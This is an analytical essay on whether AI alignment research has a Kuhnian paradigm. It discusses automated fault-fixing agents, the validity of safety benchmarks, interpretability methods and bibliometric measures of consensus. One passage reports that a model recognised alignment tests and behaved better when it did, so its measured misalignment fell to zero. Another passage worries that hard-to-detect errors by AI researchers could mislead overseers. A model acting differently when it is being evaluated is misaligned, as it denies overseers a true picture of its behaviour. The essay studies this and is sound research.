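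These problems come close to passing Kuhn's tests. Chen and colleagues chose faults that many people already studied and that a deployed model could plausibly show. Earlier successes gave grounds for expecting a solution, and the scoring rules defined in advance what would count as one. The field also seems to have something like exemplars for these faults. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that builds on an intervention published in 2023. On power seeking, 95 per cent used preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The agents worked from a shared survey of the literature, so these figures reflect what the literature contains more than what human researchers believe. But a language model rated the human proposals for these two faults slightly less original than the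 agents' usual winning methods, so the people who wrote them had probably drawn on the same stock of known methods.

Chen and colleagues paid 28 researchers to propose methods for the same benchmarks. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. Each had up to eight hours. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the best human idea closed 20 per cent of the gap. For three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general ability and scored above zero.

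The agents could test and revise their ideas, but the researchers could not. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the highest of the noisy scores from roughly 150 methods. Chen and colleagues therefore do not treat the result as a direct comparison. They see it as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them. They add that the participants may not represent the strongest alignment researchers. The fact that the contest was possible matters more than who won for the question of whether the field has puzzles. The early schools of optics could not have held such a contest, because each would have insisted on being judged by the effects it explained best.

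The study also offers limited evidence on whether a diversity of approaches helps. Thirty runs that began from a human idea did about as well as thirty in which the agents chose their own direction, and starting five agents from different human ideas did not help. The variety of methods stayed about the same or fell slightly while scores kept rising. This fits the idea that concentrating effort is safe once a problem has clear rules and a likely solution. But the runs were short, the models were small, and every agent had read the same survey. When Chen and colleagues forced the agents to propose more original methods, the winning method did much better than the usual one in the Petri tests for power seeking, but worse in those for sycophancy. So even here, trying more varied methods sometimes revealed something that the benchmark scores would have missed.

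### What the scores leave out

Kuhn's instrument maker had to show that the instrument's readings were the wavelengths described by optical theory. Nobody can do the same for measures of deception or power seeking, because no established theory connects these behaviours to a number. Chen and colleagues instead used several differently worded benchmarks, a hidden benchmark and an audit, and found that the results mostly agreed. This agreement is good evidence that the methods changed the models' behaviour and didn't just fit one test. It is weaker than a derivation from theory, because all the tests could share the same mistake and language models grade some of the answers.

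An earlier version of the study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, said that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decided whether a fix worked. The later version says only that benchmarks or evaluations fixed in advance decide this, in place of open-ended human judgement. This wording is better because fallible people chose the benchmarks. The later version also drops "reliably" from the title and limits the claim to well-characterised failures.

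In the most ambitious part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 had about 60 hours to create training data that would correct all ten faults together in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. The retrained model scored 65 per cent on the Petri audit, against 72 per cent for the version Anthropic released, and needed only about 2,400 training examples. A weaker model improving a stronger one is closer to the situation alignment researchers worry about. But this experiment measured only the ten faults, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the effects would last through extensive further training on other tasks. They also point out that some failures have no benchmark because they are new or rare, and that others may appear only when a model has been working for days.

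Other alignment work has no score to improve. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues argue that alignment research involves important "fuzzy" tasks, many of which are hard to supervise. If AI agents take these over, their output may look convincing while containing errors that neither people nor other agents notice, and a laboratory could wrongly conclude that its next model was aligned. A summary from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gives reasons to expect undetected errors to be a worse problem with AI researchers than with human ones. Training and selection would leave mainly the mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and these might not resemble human mistakes. People might be unable to evaluate some of the arguments. Models that share data and training would also tend to make the same errors, so agreement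 between them would be weak evidence. Chen and colleagues accept the distinction and say that their results may not extend to research of this kind.

Researchers can sometimes turn a fuzzy problem into a measurable one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents work on how to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision, and report that the agents outperformed human researchers. The strong model stands in for a future system and the weak model for the people overseeing it, so researchers can measure how well a method of supervision works in the experiment. How well the two models represent that future situation is still a fuzzy question.

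*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another agent that lowers measured rates of sycophancy, political bias and certain jailbreaks. All three projects came at least partly out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they show that one community can do this kind of research repeatedly but are not independent evidence that the whole field has adopted it. The public benchmarks are better evidence of wider adoption, because Chen and colleagues took them from other people's work.

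### Whether safety benchmarks measure safety

A model's score on a safety benchmark can also rise because the model has become more capable in general. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general capability across dozens of models. Scores on many of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with both capability and training computation. A company could therefore present an ordinary improvement in its models as progress on safety, which the paper calls "safetywashing". Ren and colleagues proposed defining AI safety research by goals that can be empirically separated from general progress in capability.

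Because of this correlation, a rising score is poor evidence that safety research in particular is succeeding. Such benchmarks may still measure something real, since a more capable model may be less likely to make things up. But the correlation weakens claims such as the one in *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* that models have become more aligned as they became more capable. It also matters for Kuhn's tests, because if researchers can raise the score by training a bigger model, they can solve the puzzle without understanding the problem.

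The experiment by Chen and colleagues partly answers this worry. They compared each model with itself before and after a short period of training, and a separate monitor rejected any method that copied a stronger model, so a large gain in general capability is unlikely to explain the improvements. However, their check on general ability was meant to catch losses and would not have excluded methods that produced gains. The experiment also cannot show whether more capable models score higher than less capable ones on the same benchmarks. Ren and colleagues measured that relationship, but for the models and benchmarks of 2024, so their results do not settle the question for newer ones either.

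Researchers have a different reason to distrust the scores of more recent models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a late 2025 statement by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, reports that when Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had fallen to 0 per cent. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. Anthropic's researchers then subtracted a direction associated with being evaluated from the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to roughly 8 per cent. Google DeepMind's team mentions that the direction might also have contained something related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it would have partly caused the misaligned behaviour, but does not think this happened.

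Either way, the 0 per cent score was misleading, and the error came from an ability that tends to grow with the model. Correlating safety scores with capability would not have exposed the error, because a model that really was safer would have had the same score. Researchers treated the failure as a fault in the test and fixed it, much as they would repair an instrument. Chen and colleagues now reject methods that make their larger models more aware of being tested, so a lesson from such failures has already become a rule for other researchers. The rule seems to be becoming a standard, but it works only as long as researchers can detect that awareness.

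### Tests of sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers hoped that sparse autoencoders would split a network's activity into meaningful features. From the start, they judged each new version by how accurately it reproduced the original activity and how few features it needed to do so. They could compare any two versions on these measures and steadily found better ones, but Google DeepMind says in hindsight that it did not know how to interpret the improvement. Perfect reproduction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody could say what a smaller error allowed people to do with the tool. Researchers also could not compare the features with the true ones, because nobody knows what a language model's true features are, or whether it has any.

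In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, from the same team, ran a test that made no reference to features. They asked whether sparse autoencoders would help detect users who want a model to do something harmful. The standard tool for this is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity using labelled examples. Smith and colleagues expected a classifier built on only a few features to ignore accidental patterns in the training examples and so do better on unfamiliar prompts.

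They used the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, one of Google's open models. They trained the classifiers on 4,046 prompts, checked them on another 1,014 and tested them on 3,850 prompts from different sources. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and the test set used jailbreaks that were not in the training data. Other prompts contained harmful text but made a harmless request, such as repeating the text in capital letters.

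On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the linear probe scored 1.0 on the training and checking sets and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A classifier using one feature from the sparse autoencoder could not fit the training set. One using about twenty features could, but it did distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the model's activity also scored about 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, with a much smaller drop on the training set, so the autoencoder had discarded some of the relevant information.

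Sparse autoencoders did help the team find a flaw in the training data. While looking through the features, the team noticed that the harmless prompts included questions and the harmful ones did not, so a classifier could have scored well by looking for question marks. They corrected this before the final comparison. The correction probably helped the linear probe too, since it would have picked up the same pattern, so the comparison slightly understates what the autoencoder contributed. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni et al., 2025) found that simpler methods could detect such flaws about as well. It also found that sparse autoencoders occasionally beat other methods on individual datasets, but that adding them to a combination of methods did not consistently improve results.

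Smith and colleagues' measurement is clear, but its implications for sparse autoencoders are much less clear. They suggested that harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect autoencoder would fail this test. The autoencoder may also have missed the right concepts or learned them badly, or it may have represented accidental patterns as faithfully as real ones. The team guessed that several of these explanations were partly true, and became less sure that even an ideal sparse autoencoder should beat a linear probe on unfamiliar prompts. In a discussion of *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, one participant said that such results were not very important to people who had only ever wanted to use sparse autoencoders to discover features that nobody was looking for.

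In Kuhn's account of a field with a paradigm, this failure would have counted against the people who built the autoencoder, but here it raised doubts about the test and about whether the features exist at all. The team still gave less priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, mainly because several other groups had reported disappointing results on different tasks. It speculated that the field had invested too much in the method, but did not claim that the method could not be fixed.

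Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) have since tested the features more directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, they built artificial data whose true features they knew, and found that sparse autoencoders recovered only 9 per cent of them. Because the true features are known, anyone could check whether a new method did better. The result applies to real networks only if their activity is built up from features in roughly the way the artificial data was, and interpretability researchers disagree about whether it is.

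### The dispute over practical results

Google DeepMind's team concluded from its experience with sparse autoencoders that interpretability researchers should start with a "North Star", an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, such as stopping models from behaving differently when they are being tested. Researchers should then choose a proxy task, which is an objective test on current models that tracks progress towards the goal, and try the simplest methods first. A proxy task is good if success at it would make the researchers believe they were closer to the goal. The team wanted ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole networks to be judged in the same way.

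The proposal is meant to connect a measurable result with the question that alignment researchers want to answer, a step that benchmark research often leaves for later. But its test of a good task depends on what the researcher already believes. The team expects the first really dangerous systems to be fairly similar to present language models, and concedes that its approach, like most experimental safety work, will be less useful to people who expect something very different. Two laboratories with different expectations could follow the proposal exactly and still reject each other's tasks. The team also warns that optimising a proxy too hard will break its link with the goal. For example, a lie detector that only catches a model when it openly plans to lie would do very well on a test made of such cases but miss strategic deception.

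A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* welcomed it as a sign of maturity. The commenter quoted Kuhn's remark that paradigms gain their status by solving a few problems that practitioners have come to see as acute, and said that solving such problems proves a field has become paradigmatic. This reads too much into Kuhn, because in his remark practitioners agree on which problems are acute before a paradigm wins by solving them. If one laboratory chooses a task and solves it, the others still have to accept that the task was worth solving.

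Some researchers disagree. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Leo Gao defends the aim of fully understanding how neural networks work. He sees the discovery of simpler circuits (parts of a network that carry out a particular computation) as progress, and wants rigorous evidence that they accurately reflect what the network does. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* agrees that research needs grounding in real behaviour and data, but argues that both sides miss something.

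A forum post called *the pragmatic interpretability trap* makes the most direct objection. It argues that researchers who try to judge their work both by how well it helps them understand a model and by how well it changes the model's behaviour will end up using only the second measure. Results on that measure are easy to quantify, and researchers who study a model's internals have to compete on it against people who skip this demanding step. The work that survives will be whatever beat simpler methods, whether or not anyone learned from it. The post's example is a tool in which one language model describes another's internal activity in words. The tool's makers admit that it may describe reasoning that isn't there, so it could appear useful for monitoring without explaining anything.

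The post gives no evidence that laboratories have dropped good research for this reason. Google DeepMind's proposal also leaves more room for understanding than the objection suggests. One of its proxy tasks is a game in which some researchers train a hidden goal into a model and others, who don't know the goal, try to find it. This tests more than behaviour. The proposal also allows a period of free exploration before a researcher has to find a task.

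But the history of the proposal's leading example gives the objectors some support. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 began when Anthropic's researchers wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Jack Lindsey, whose team did the work, finds objective tasks useful for checking a final result but not particularly helpful before then. Google DeepMind's team replies that Lindsey's group has unusual access to new models and unusually good judgement, so others should not expect the same success from following their curiosity. That may be true, but it would be hard to test because groups that explore and find nothing rarely publish.

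The two sides disagree about what makes a result good. They can agree that a linear probe outperformed a sparse autoencoder and still disagree about whether that counts against the autoencoder, because Gao's kind of progress could continue for years without an autoencoder outperforming a probe. Each side's standard favours its own work, as we would expect if Kuhn was right that standards come as part of a paradigm.

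### A new basic concept

Some interpretability researchers are still proposing what the basic objects of study should be. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduce two concepts, the Jacobian lens and the J-space. The lens is a way of finding out which words a network's internal activity disposes it to say, now or later. For each layer ℓ of the network, they compute an average:

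J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t]

Here h_ℓ,t is the activity at layer ℓ and position t in the text, and h_final,t′ is the activity in the last layer at the same position or a later one. The fraction measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The average, written E, is taken over positions and a thousand texts, so it captures what the activity tends to make the model say in general, not its effect in one particular text. Combining this average with the step that turns the last layer's activity into words gives every item in the model's vocabulary its own direction in each layer. The J-space is the set of activity patterns formed by adding together a small number of these directions.

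Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, a theory of conscious access in neuroscience. According to that theory, most processing in the brain happens separately and unconsciously, and a thought becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a space shared by many processes. They chose the J-space's directions because the model could put them into words, then looked for other properties of a workspace. They report that the model can hold a concept in the J-space on request, uses the J-space for silent reasoning, applies its contents flexibly to different tasks, and does most of its processing elsewhere. When they suppressed the J-space, the model still produced fluent text but did poorly at more complex reasoning. They do not claim to have found the full structure that the theory describes in the brain, and they take no position on whether models have experiences.

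Gurnee and colleagues also tested a prediction of their account that could have failed. If a model reasons silently with things it might say, then training it to state ethical principles when interrupted should improve its behaviour even when nobody interrupts it. The training produced a measurable improvement, which largely disappeared when they removed the corresponding concepts from the J-space. Their account is at least an attempt at the kind of causal and falsifiable explanation that *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls for.

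Mature sciences also introduce new concepts, so a new concept does not make a field preparadigmatic. Gurnee and colleagues also keep part of the older framework, since they still describe a network's activity as a sum of a few active features and treat the J-space as one part of that activity. But the field had no definition of a workspace in a language model, so they had to decide for themselves what would qualify as one. They also admit that the number of directions one may add together is somewhat arbitrary, and that the basic form of the lens finds only concepts that the model's vocabulary can express in a single unit, usually a word or part of one.

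Anthropic sought outside criticism from Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, among others. Its *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* introduces them as two of the scientists who developed the version of global workspace theory behind much of the work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), Dehaene and Naccache say that they exchanged several rounds of questions with Lindsey in May and June 2026, and that the report changed partly in response. This gives some support to Sharkey's claim that interpretability takes its ideas from neuroscience. It also suggests that the borrowing continues, and that researchers turn to neuroscientists for standards they do not yet have themselves, although the theory has rivals even within neuroscience.

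### How far each line of work has come

Research on well-characterised failures meets Kuhn's tests for normal science. Its problems are public, outsiders can check the results, and researchers reasonably expect to make progress. It meets them only as a set of puzzles about measured behaviour in present models. A perfect score on all ten faults would not show how a model behaves in situations that no benchmark covers.

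Research on evaluation is less settled. Researchers agree that a test must not reward a model for being larger or for recognising the test, and they have begun to build this into their methods, but they cannot yet show that a good result is free of both problems. They therefore share a problem but have only partial standards for solving it. It may become a puzzle if they find a reliable way to detect when a model has recognised a test.

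Researchers using sparse autoencoders did normal science on small technical questions, such as how to reproduce a network's activity with fewer features. They had no agreed way to find out whether the features mean anything, so that question never became a puzzle for normal science. Artificial data with known features could change that if the rival camps accept it as a fair test.

So far, only one school judges interpretability by practical results. This would become the field's standard if people who seek full understanding began to drop projects that fail it, but Gao's reply suggests they won't do so soon.

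It is too early to classify work on the J-space. The people who proposed the concept have used it to make a successful prediction, which can't be said of many new concepts. It could become an exemplar if other groups use the lens to solve their own problems and can agree, when it fails, on whether the lens or its user is at fault.

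## What published texts and citations can show about agreement in a field

Surveys cover only the researchers who answer them, and what an experiment shows about a field depends on which experiment one picks. Publications are a broader record, written by many people who were not trying to describe their field. Kuhn said that members of a field with a paradigm take the same foundations for granted. If he was right, their agreement should show in the words they use and the papers they cite.

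Sociologists and historians of science have looked for signs of agreement in published texts and citations for decades. *Measuring Paradigmaticness of Disciplines Using Text* (Evans, Gomez and McFarland, 2016) reviews the early attempts, including an index that Derek de Solla Price proposed in 1970. It measured how quickly a field's citations go out of date, on the theory that old papers soon lose their use where discovery is fast. The index matched the usual ranking of the sciences from hard to soft, but six years later other researchers showed that it reflected how fast each literature was growing. When a field doubles in size every few years, most of the papers anyone could cite are recent, whether or not they contain discoveries. Alignment has grown very quickly, so on Price's index it would probably have looked like a hard science.

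In a 1983 study, Stephen Cole found consensus in the knowledge in undergraduate textbooks. At the research frontier, he examined peer reviews and citations and found few differences in agreement between disciplines at opposite ends of the hierarchy of the sciences. Alignment has little textbook knowledge, and almost all of its work is at the frontier. If physicists reviewing new work disagree about as much as sociologists do, then disagreement about new alignment papers is weak evidence that the field has no paradigm.

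### Word counts in eight disciplines

Evans and colleagues took a 5 per cent random sample of the articles that Web of Science, a database of academic journals, assigns to physics, chemistry, biology, mathematics, psychology, economics, sociology and political science. The sample contained 167,959 articles from 1991 to 2011. They used only the titles and abstracts, and divided them into seven three-year periods.

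Their measure of consensus is how far a discipline concentrates its language on a few words. They reasoned that people who share a paradigm keep using the terms of the same theories and methods, whereas rival schools each bring their own. The formula is

consensus = 1 − H / H_max, where H = −Σ p_w log p_w and H_max = log V

Here p_w is the fraction of words in the sample that are w, and V is the number of different words. H is the entropy of the vocabulary, which is highest when writers use every word equally often. Dividing by that maximum puts disciplines with vocabularies of different sizes on one scale.

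Suppose a discipline's texts use only four words. If each word makes up a quarter of the text, the entropy is 2 bits, the maximum for four words, so consensus is 0. If one word makes up 0.7 of the text and the others 0.1 each, the entropy falls to about 1.36 bits and consensus rises to 1 − 1.36/2, or about 0.32. A text that used a single word almost all the time would score close to 1.

The other two measures, turnover and stability, compare each period with the one before. Evans and colleagues calculate turnover, which they call rapid discovery, by counting the words that appear in both periods, dividing by the square root of the product of the two vocabulary sizes, and subtracting the result from 1. How often a word is used doesn't affect the score, so the many rare words at the edge of a discipline largely determine it. For stability, they make the same kind of comparison with word frequencies,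 so the most common words matter most.

Turnover and stability can both be high. In the four-word discipline described earlier, the words appear 70, 10, 10 and 10 times. If writers in the next period still use the most common word 70 times but replace the other three, turnover is 0.75 and stability is 0.94. If they keep all four words but a different one becomes the most common, turnover is 0 and stability drops to 0.31. Evans and colleagues expected the first pattern in a discipline with a paradigm, where most new ideas come and go while the core stays fixed. They expected something like the second where people keep debating the same topics but the central issue keeps changing.

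As a group, the natural sciences scored higher than the social sciences on all three measures. The disciplines ranked in close to the conventional order on consensus. On stability, physics came first, followed by chemistry, mathematics, economics, biology, psychology, sociology and political science. Economics ranked higher than expected, and Evans and colleagues suggested that its growing use of mathematical models might be the reason. Turnover matched the conventional order least. Chemistry had the most, and biology had more than physics. Sociology and political science had more turnover than economics and psychology, although academics usually rank sociology and political science as softer.

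Cronbach's alpha, a statistic that approaches 1 when several measures rise and fall together, was 0.73. Researchers commonly treat a value above 0.7 as acceptable, and Evans and colleagues concluded that the three measures reflect one underlying quality. But consensus and stability are bound to be related, because heavy use of a few words tends to raise both. Turnover is more independent of the other two, and it fitted expectations least.

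### Weaknesses of the word counts

The main evidence that the measures work is that they roughly reproduce the conventional ranking of hard and soft sciences. Kindel's (2019) *Measuring paradigmaticness*, slides for a Princeton University seminar, has "(?!)" after the idea of treating such rankings as the truth to test against. Academics may rank physics above sociology because of its prestige or its mathematics, and a measure that tracked either would pass the same test. Evans and colleagues treated mismatches with the ranking as findings about the disciplines. When turnover did not fit, they suggested that discovery may contribute less than consensus to a discipline's reputation. They may be right, but if mismatches are read this way, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the measure. A better test would be to take a field whose historians agree on when it acquired a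 paradigm and see whether its scores changed at that time.

Sample size may also have affected the scores. A large body of text has a few very common words and many rare ones. As a sample grows, new rare words keep appearing, which raises the maximum entropy but hardly changes the actual entropy, so the consensus score tends to rise even if nobody agrees more. The physics sample contained about 5.1 million words, roughly 20 times as many as the sociology sample. Sample size cannot explain all the differences, because mathematics showed more consensus than economics with about the same size sample. Alignment is small and growing, though, so anyone scoring it would still have to compare samples of equal length or risk repeating Price's mistake.

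Researchers can also use the same vocabulary and hold different beliefs. Jha and colleagues found at least three concepts of alignment in machine-learning papers, and people who hold any of them use the word "alignment" constantly. Evans and colleagues argue that when a word has several meanings, the neighbouring words usually reveal which one is meant. When they repeated their analysis with two-word phrases, the results correlated with the originals at 0.94 or higher. That mostly answers the worry about ambiguity, but people who use a term in the same sense can still disagree. Two interpretability researchers can mean the same thing by "sparse autoencoder features" while one believes that the features are real and the other does not. Different vocabulary can also be mistaken for disagreement, since "mixed selectivity" and "polysemantic neurons" are names for much the same thing.

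Kindel also asked whether paradigms belong to disciplines or to subfields and topics. This may be the most important objection for alignment. In what Masterman called a multiple-paradigm field, each subfield has its own terms. Pooling all the field's abstracts would therefore make its vocabulary look scattered, and the field would be hard to tell from one with no paradigm.

### Citations and conceptual cores

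Researchers can use citations to study agreement on one question at a time. In *The temporal structure of scientific consensus formation* (2010), Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman drew networks of the papers on a scientific question and looked for clusters of papers that mostly cite each other. Modularity measures this clustering as the share of citations that stay within a cluster minus the share expected by chance. With two clusters of equal size, about half the citations would stay inside by chance, so modularity is 0.4 if 90 per cent stay inside and 0.1 if 60 per cent do.

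Shwed and Bearman tried the method on questions that scientists had since settled, including whether smoking causes cancer and whether coffee does. As consensus formed, the divisions between clusters became less important to the network as a whole. They then applied the method to two questions contested at the time, whether mobile phones cause cancer and how vaccines relate to autism. Later, adams and Light (2015) used it in *Scientific consensus, the law, and same sex parenting outcomes* to test a remark by Justice Antonin Scalia in the US Supreme Court that sociologists disagreed considerably about how children of same-sex couples fare. They found that the literature had reached a consensus early in the twenty-first century that these children fare no differently from others. The method can therefore correct a false impression that experts are divided. It shows when researchers have closed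 a question, but not whether their answer is correct.

Jeroen Bruggeman, Vincent Traag and Justus Uitermark objected in *Detecting Communities through Network Data* (2012) that Shwed and Bearman had taken a lack of citations to mean disagreement. They wanted to separate citations that support a paper from those that attack it. Shwed and Bearman replied in *Symmetry Is Beautiful* (2012) that only experts can make that distinction, and that they had designed their method to avoid relying on experts, who may be parties to the dispute. An outsider judging alignment would like a measure that does not depend on the schools' opinions of one another. But schools of alignment research may ignore each other because they work on different problems, and the method would then wrongly record disagreement.

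According to *Mapping Interdisciplinary Fields*, research on HIV and AIDS advanced rapidly after 1988. Yet the field's modularity, the degree to which its network divides into separate clusters, generally rose over the next two decades. Specialisation explains this rise more easily than growing disagreement about the disease does. Modularity also fell sharply after the two journals in the study began to put discipline-like labels on their articles. *The network structure of scientific revolutions* (Ju, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) studied links between encyclopedia articles and treated each cluster of concepts as a paradigm, so a separate cluster there is closer to a sign of agreement than of disagreement.

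Shwed and Bearman did not intend their method for whole disciplines, where they considered some dispute normal and harmless. It would suit a narrow question in alignment, such as whether sparse autoencoders find features that neural networks really use, but only if the citation network were complete. *Reconnecting Fragmented Citation Networks with Semantic Augmentation* (2026) warns that missing links can split a citation network into pieces that match no real community. Many alignment researchers publish in forum posts and refer to earlier work with hyperlinks, which a database of journal citations is likely to miss. One could instead look at shared references. *Bibliometric Evidence for a Hierarchy of the Sciences* sampled papers published almost simultaneously, so that any shared references came from a common background and not from one author reading the other.

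A third possible sign of agreement is the number of conceptual cores in a field. In *Conceptual structure and the growth of scientific knowledge*, Kedrick, Levitskaya and Funk (2022) linked concepts that appeared in the same abstract, using 582,679 physics papers and about two million social science papers. A core is a set of concepts with many links to one another, surrounded by more specialised concepts that link mainly to the core. They also compiled 42 words that express consensus, such as "agree" and "support", and counted them in 3,226 physics abstracts that commented on earlier work. Abstracts from subfields with fewer cores contained more of these words, which fits the idea that agreement goes with a common foundation.

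The association is statistically significant but not strongly so, and it covers only physics. The consensus words also measure something narrower than agreement among scientists. In the example from Kedrick and colleagues, physicists report that a simulation is in "excellent agreement" with experiments and with another group's calculation. Results can match in this way while scientists in the field still disagree about what they mean.

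The number of cores is also a poor guide to how paradigmatic a field is. It rose over time in all three branches of physics, by between 77 and 251 per cent, and fell by about 20 per cent in economics and 53 per cent in psychology. Kedrick and colleagues explain that the new cores in physics were small and that concepts were gathering around the largest ones, so the increase does not show that physicists were losing their common foundation. Anyone counting subfields in alignment would need to take the same care, because many small specialities can share one foundation.

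Kedrick and colleagues also studied disruptive papers, meaning those that later authors cite without citing the work those papers built on. These were more common when a subfield had fewer cores and when its core concepts changed more from year to year. If the pattern carried over to alignment, the field would produce more disruptive papers with a common foundation that researchers were willing to revise than with separate schools or a fixed orthodoxy. But the study covered established disciplines, whose subfields had plenty of shared concepts to revise.

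### What researchers have counted in alignment

Most bibliometric work on alignment sorts papers into topics. Jan Kirchner and colleagues collected the field's existing writing for *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), and reported that the field was growing quickly, with several subfields emerging in parallel. They divided the texts into five clusters, but they chose that number themselves, and the same procedure would have divided any field's texts into five. Analysts at CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, started with clusters of papers linked by citations for *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, and picked out those containing many papers that seemed relevant to robustness, interpretability or reward learning.

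*Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) groups language processing papers into ten clusters. Depending on the cluster, alignment means satisfying people's preferences, avoiding bias, obeying safety constraints, adapting to individual users, or being compatible with human values and morals. This supports Jha and colleagues' claim that the word covers several concepts. But a mature field would also produce clusters, and none of these maps shows whether researchers in different clusters disagree or have merely divided up the work.

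Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, studied who works with whom. They collected 102,329 papers from 12 conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics or safety between 2020 and 2025, then used keywords and a language model to narrow these to 6,442. They labelled a paper "safety" if it matched only safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and "ethics" if it matched only ethics keywords. There were 2,874 safety papers, 2,959 ethics papers and 609 mixed ones. They then labelled authors by their papers and drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

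Their main result is that 83.1 per cent of collaborations took place within safety or within ethics. The figure was 73.5 per cent for safety researchers alone and 68.2 per cent for ethics researchers. These three percentages are exactly consistent if the calculation leaves out every collaboration that involves a mixed author, and mixed authors make up 51 per cent of the network. The result would then describe only the other half. The separation among those authors is real, since only about half of their collaborations would have stayed within one group if they had chosen partners without regard to the label. But it does not follow that four-fifths of all collaboration in the field stays within one group.

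Roytburg and Miller also report that the connections between the communities depend on very few people. Their abstract attributes more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their table gives this result for authors. The 5 per cent of authors with the most collaborators lay on 88.1 per cent of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When the safety and ethics labels were shuffled at random, the figure was still 86.4 per cent. The dependence on a few people is therefore mostly a feature of the whole network, in which some researchers have a great many co-authors, and is weak evidence of a divide between safety and ethics. Better evidence is that only 16.9 per cent of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, against 21.5 per cent with shuffled labels.

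Co-authorship is a reasonable way to find groups in Kuhn's sense, but Roytburg and Miller acknowledge that it measures social and institutional separation, and that people who never write together may still read one another. Their study also concerns the division between safety and ethics, whereas those who call alignment preparadigmatic mostly mean divisions within safety, such as the one between agent foundations and experiments on language models. The study counts both of these as safety research. It also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the conceptual work appears.

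Keivan Navaie's *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* examines how alignment papers support their claims. He registered a plan for two people to code at least 30 papers, and in July 2026 he reported a pilot in which he had coded ten alone. Four were about training models on human feedback, three about testing them for unsafe behaviour, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. Of the ten, nine substantively discussed limitations or remaining risk, four reported worst-case or adversarial results, one met his standard for transparency, and one met his standard for complete reporting.

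None of the ten papers cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. With so few papers, the 95 per cent interval for the true rate runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent. The upper limit is 3.84/(10 + 3.84), where 3.84 is 1.96 squared. Navaie concludes that independent verification cannot be common in alignment research.

Navaie's marker makes verification look rarer than it is. Other groups usually check a result after its publication, so the original paper cannot cite the check. Researchers in several laboratories did test sparse autoencoders, for example, but a reader would find those tests in later papers. He also did not code papers from any other field, so we do not know whether ten physics papers would have done better. The completed study should narrow the interval and show whether a second coder agrees, but it would not fix the timing problem. Even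 an accurate low rate would not show that alignment is preparadigmatic, since researchers can share problems and methods and still have little incentive to check each other's work.

### What a text study of alignment would have to find

Nobody appears to have applied Evans and colleagues' three measures to alignment. Evans and colleagues say the measures could easily be used on text from the internet, so forum posts could be included. A score for alignment would mean little without a comparison to texts of the same kind, length and years from a field whose state is less in doubt. Ordinary machine-learning research is the obvious candidate, because many alignment researchers trained in it.

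I would expect the most useful comparison to be between the whole field and its parts.

The researcher could use co-authorship to identify groups, then score each group's writing separately and all the writing pooled, using samples of equal length. If alignment has no puzzle-solving paradigm anywhere, each group's vocabulary should be nearly as scattered as the whole field's, and its central terms should keep changing as old topics return. If alignment has several paradigms, groups such as interpretability researchers should score about as high as established parts of machine learning, the pooled writing should score much lower, and papers from different groups should share few references. If the whole field shares a paradigm, the pooled writing should score almost as high as each group's, and references should overlap across groups.

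Evans and colleagues also suggest that a change of paradigm might appear as two successive periods in which a field's vocabulary is concentrated, but on different words. Alignment writing from before and after the arrival of large language models might well show this pattern. The pattern could also arise without anyone changing their mind, if newcomers from machine learning came to outnumber the people who had been writing about agents and goals.

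The vocabulary of alignment papers would distort the scores for both consensus and turnover. Words such as "model" and "training" are common in experimental papers because the research uses machine learning, so they would raise the consensus score even if researchers didn't agree about alignment. Removing words that are equally common in ordinary machine-learning papers would reduce this problem. Turnover would be harder to correct, because the names of new models and benchmarks enter abstracts and disappear within a year or two, which raises the score even though few people would call it discovery.

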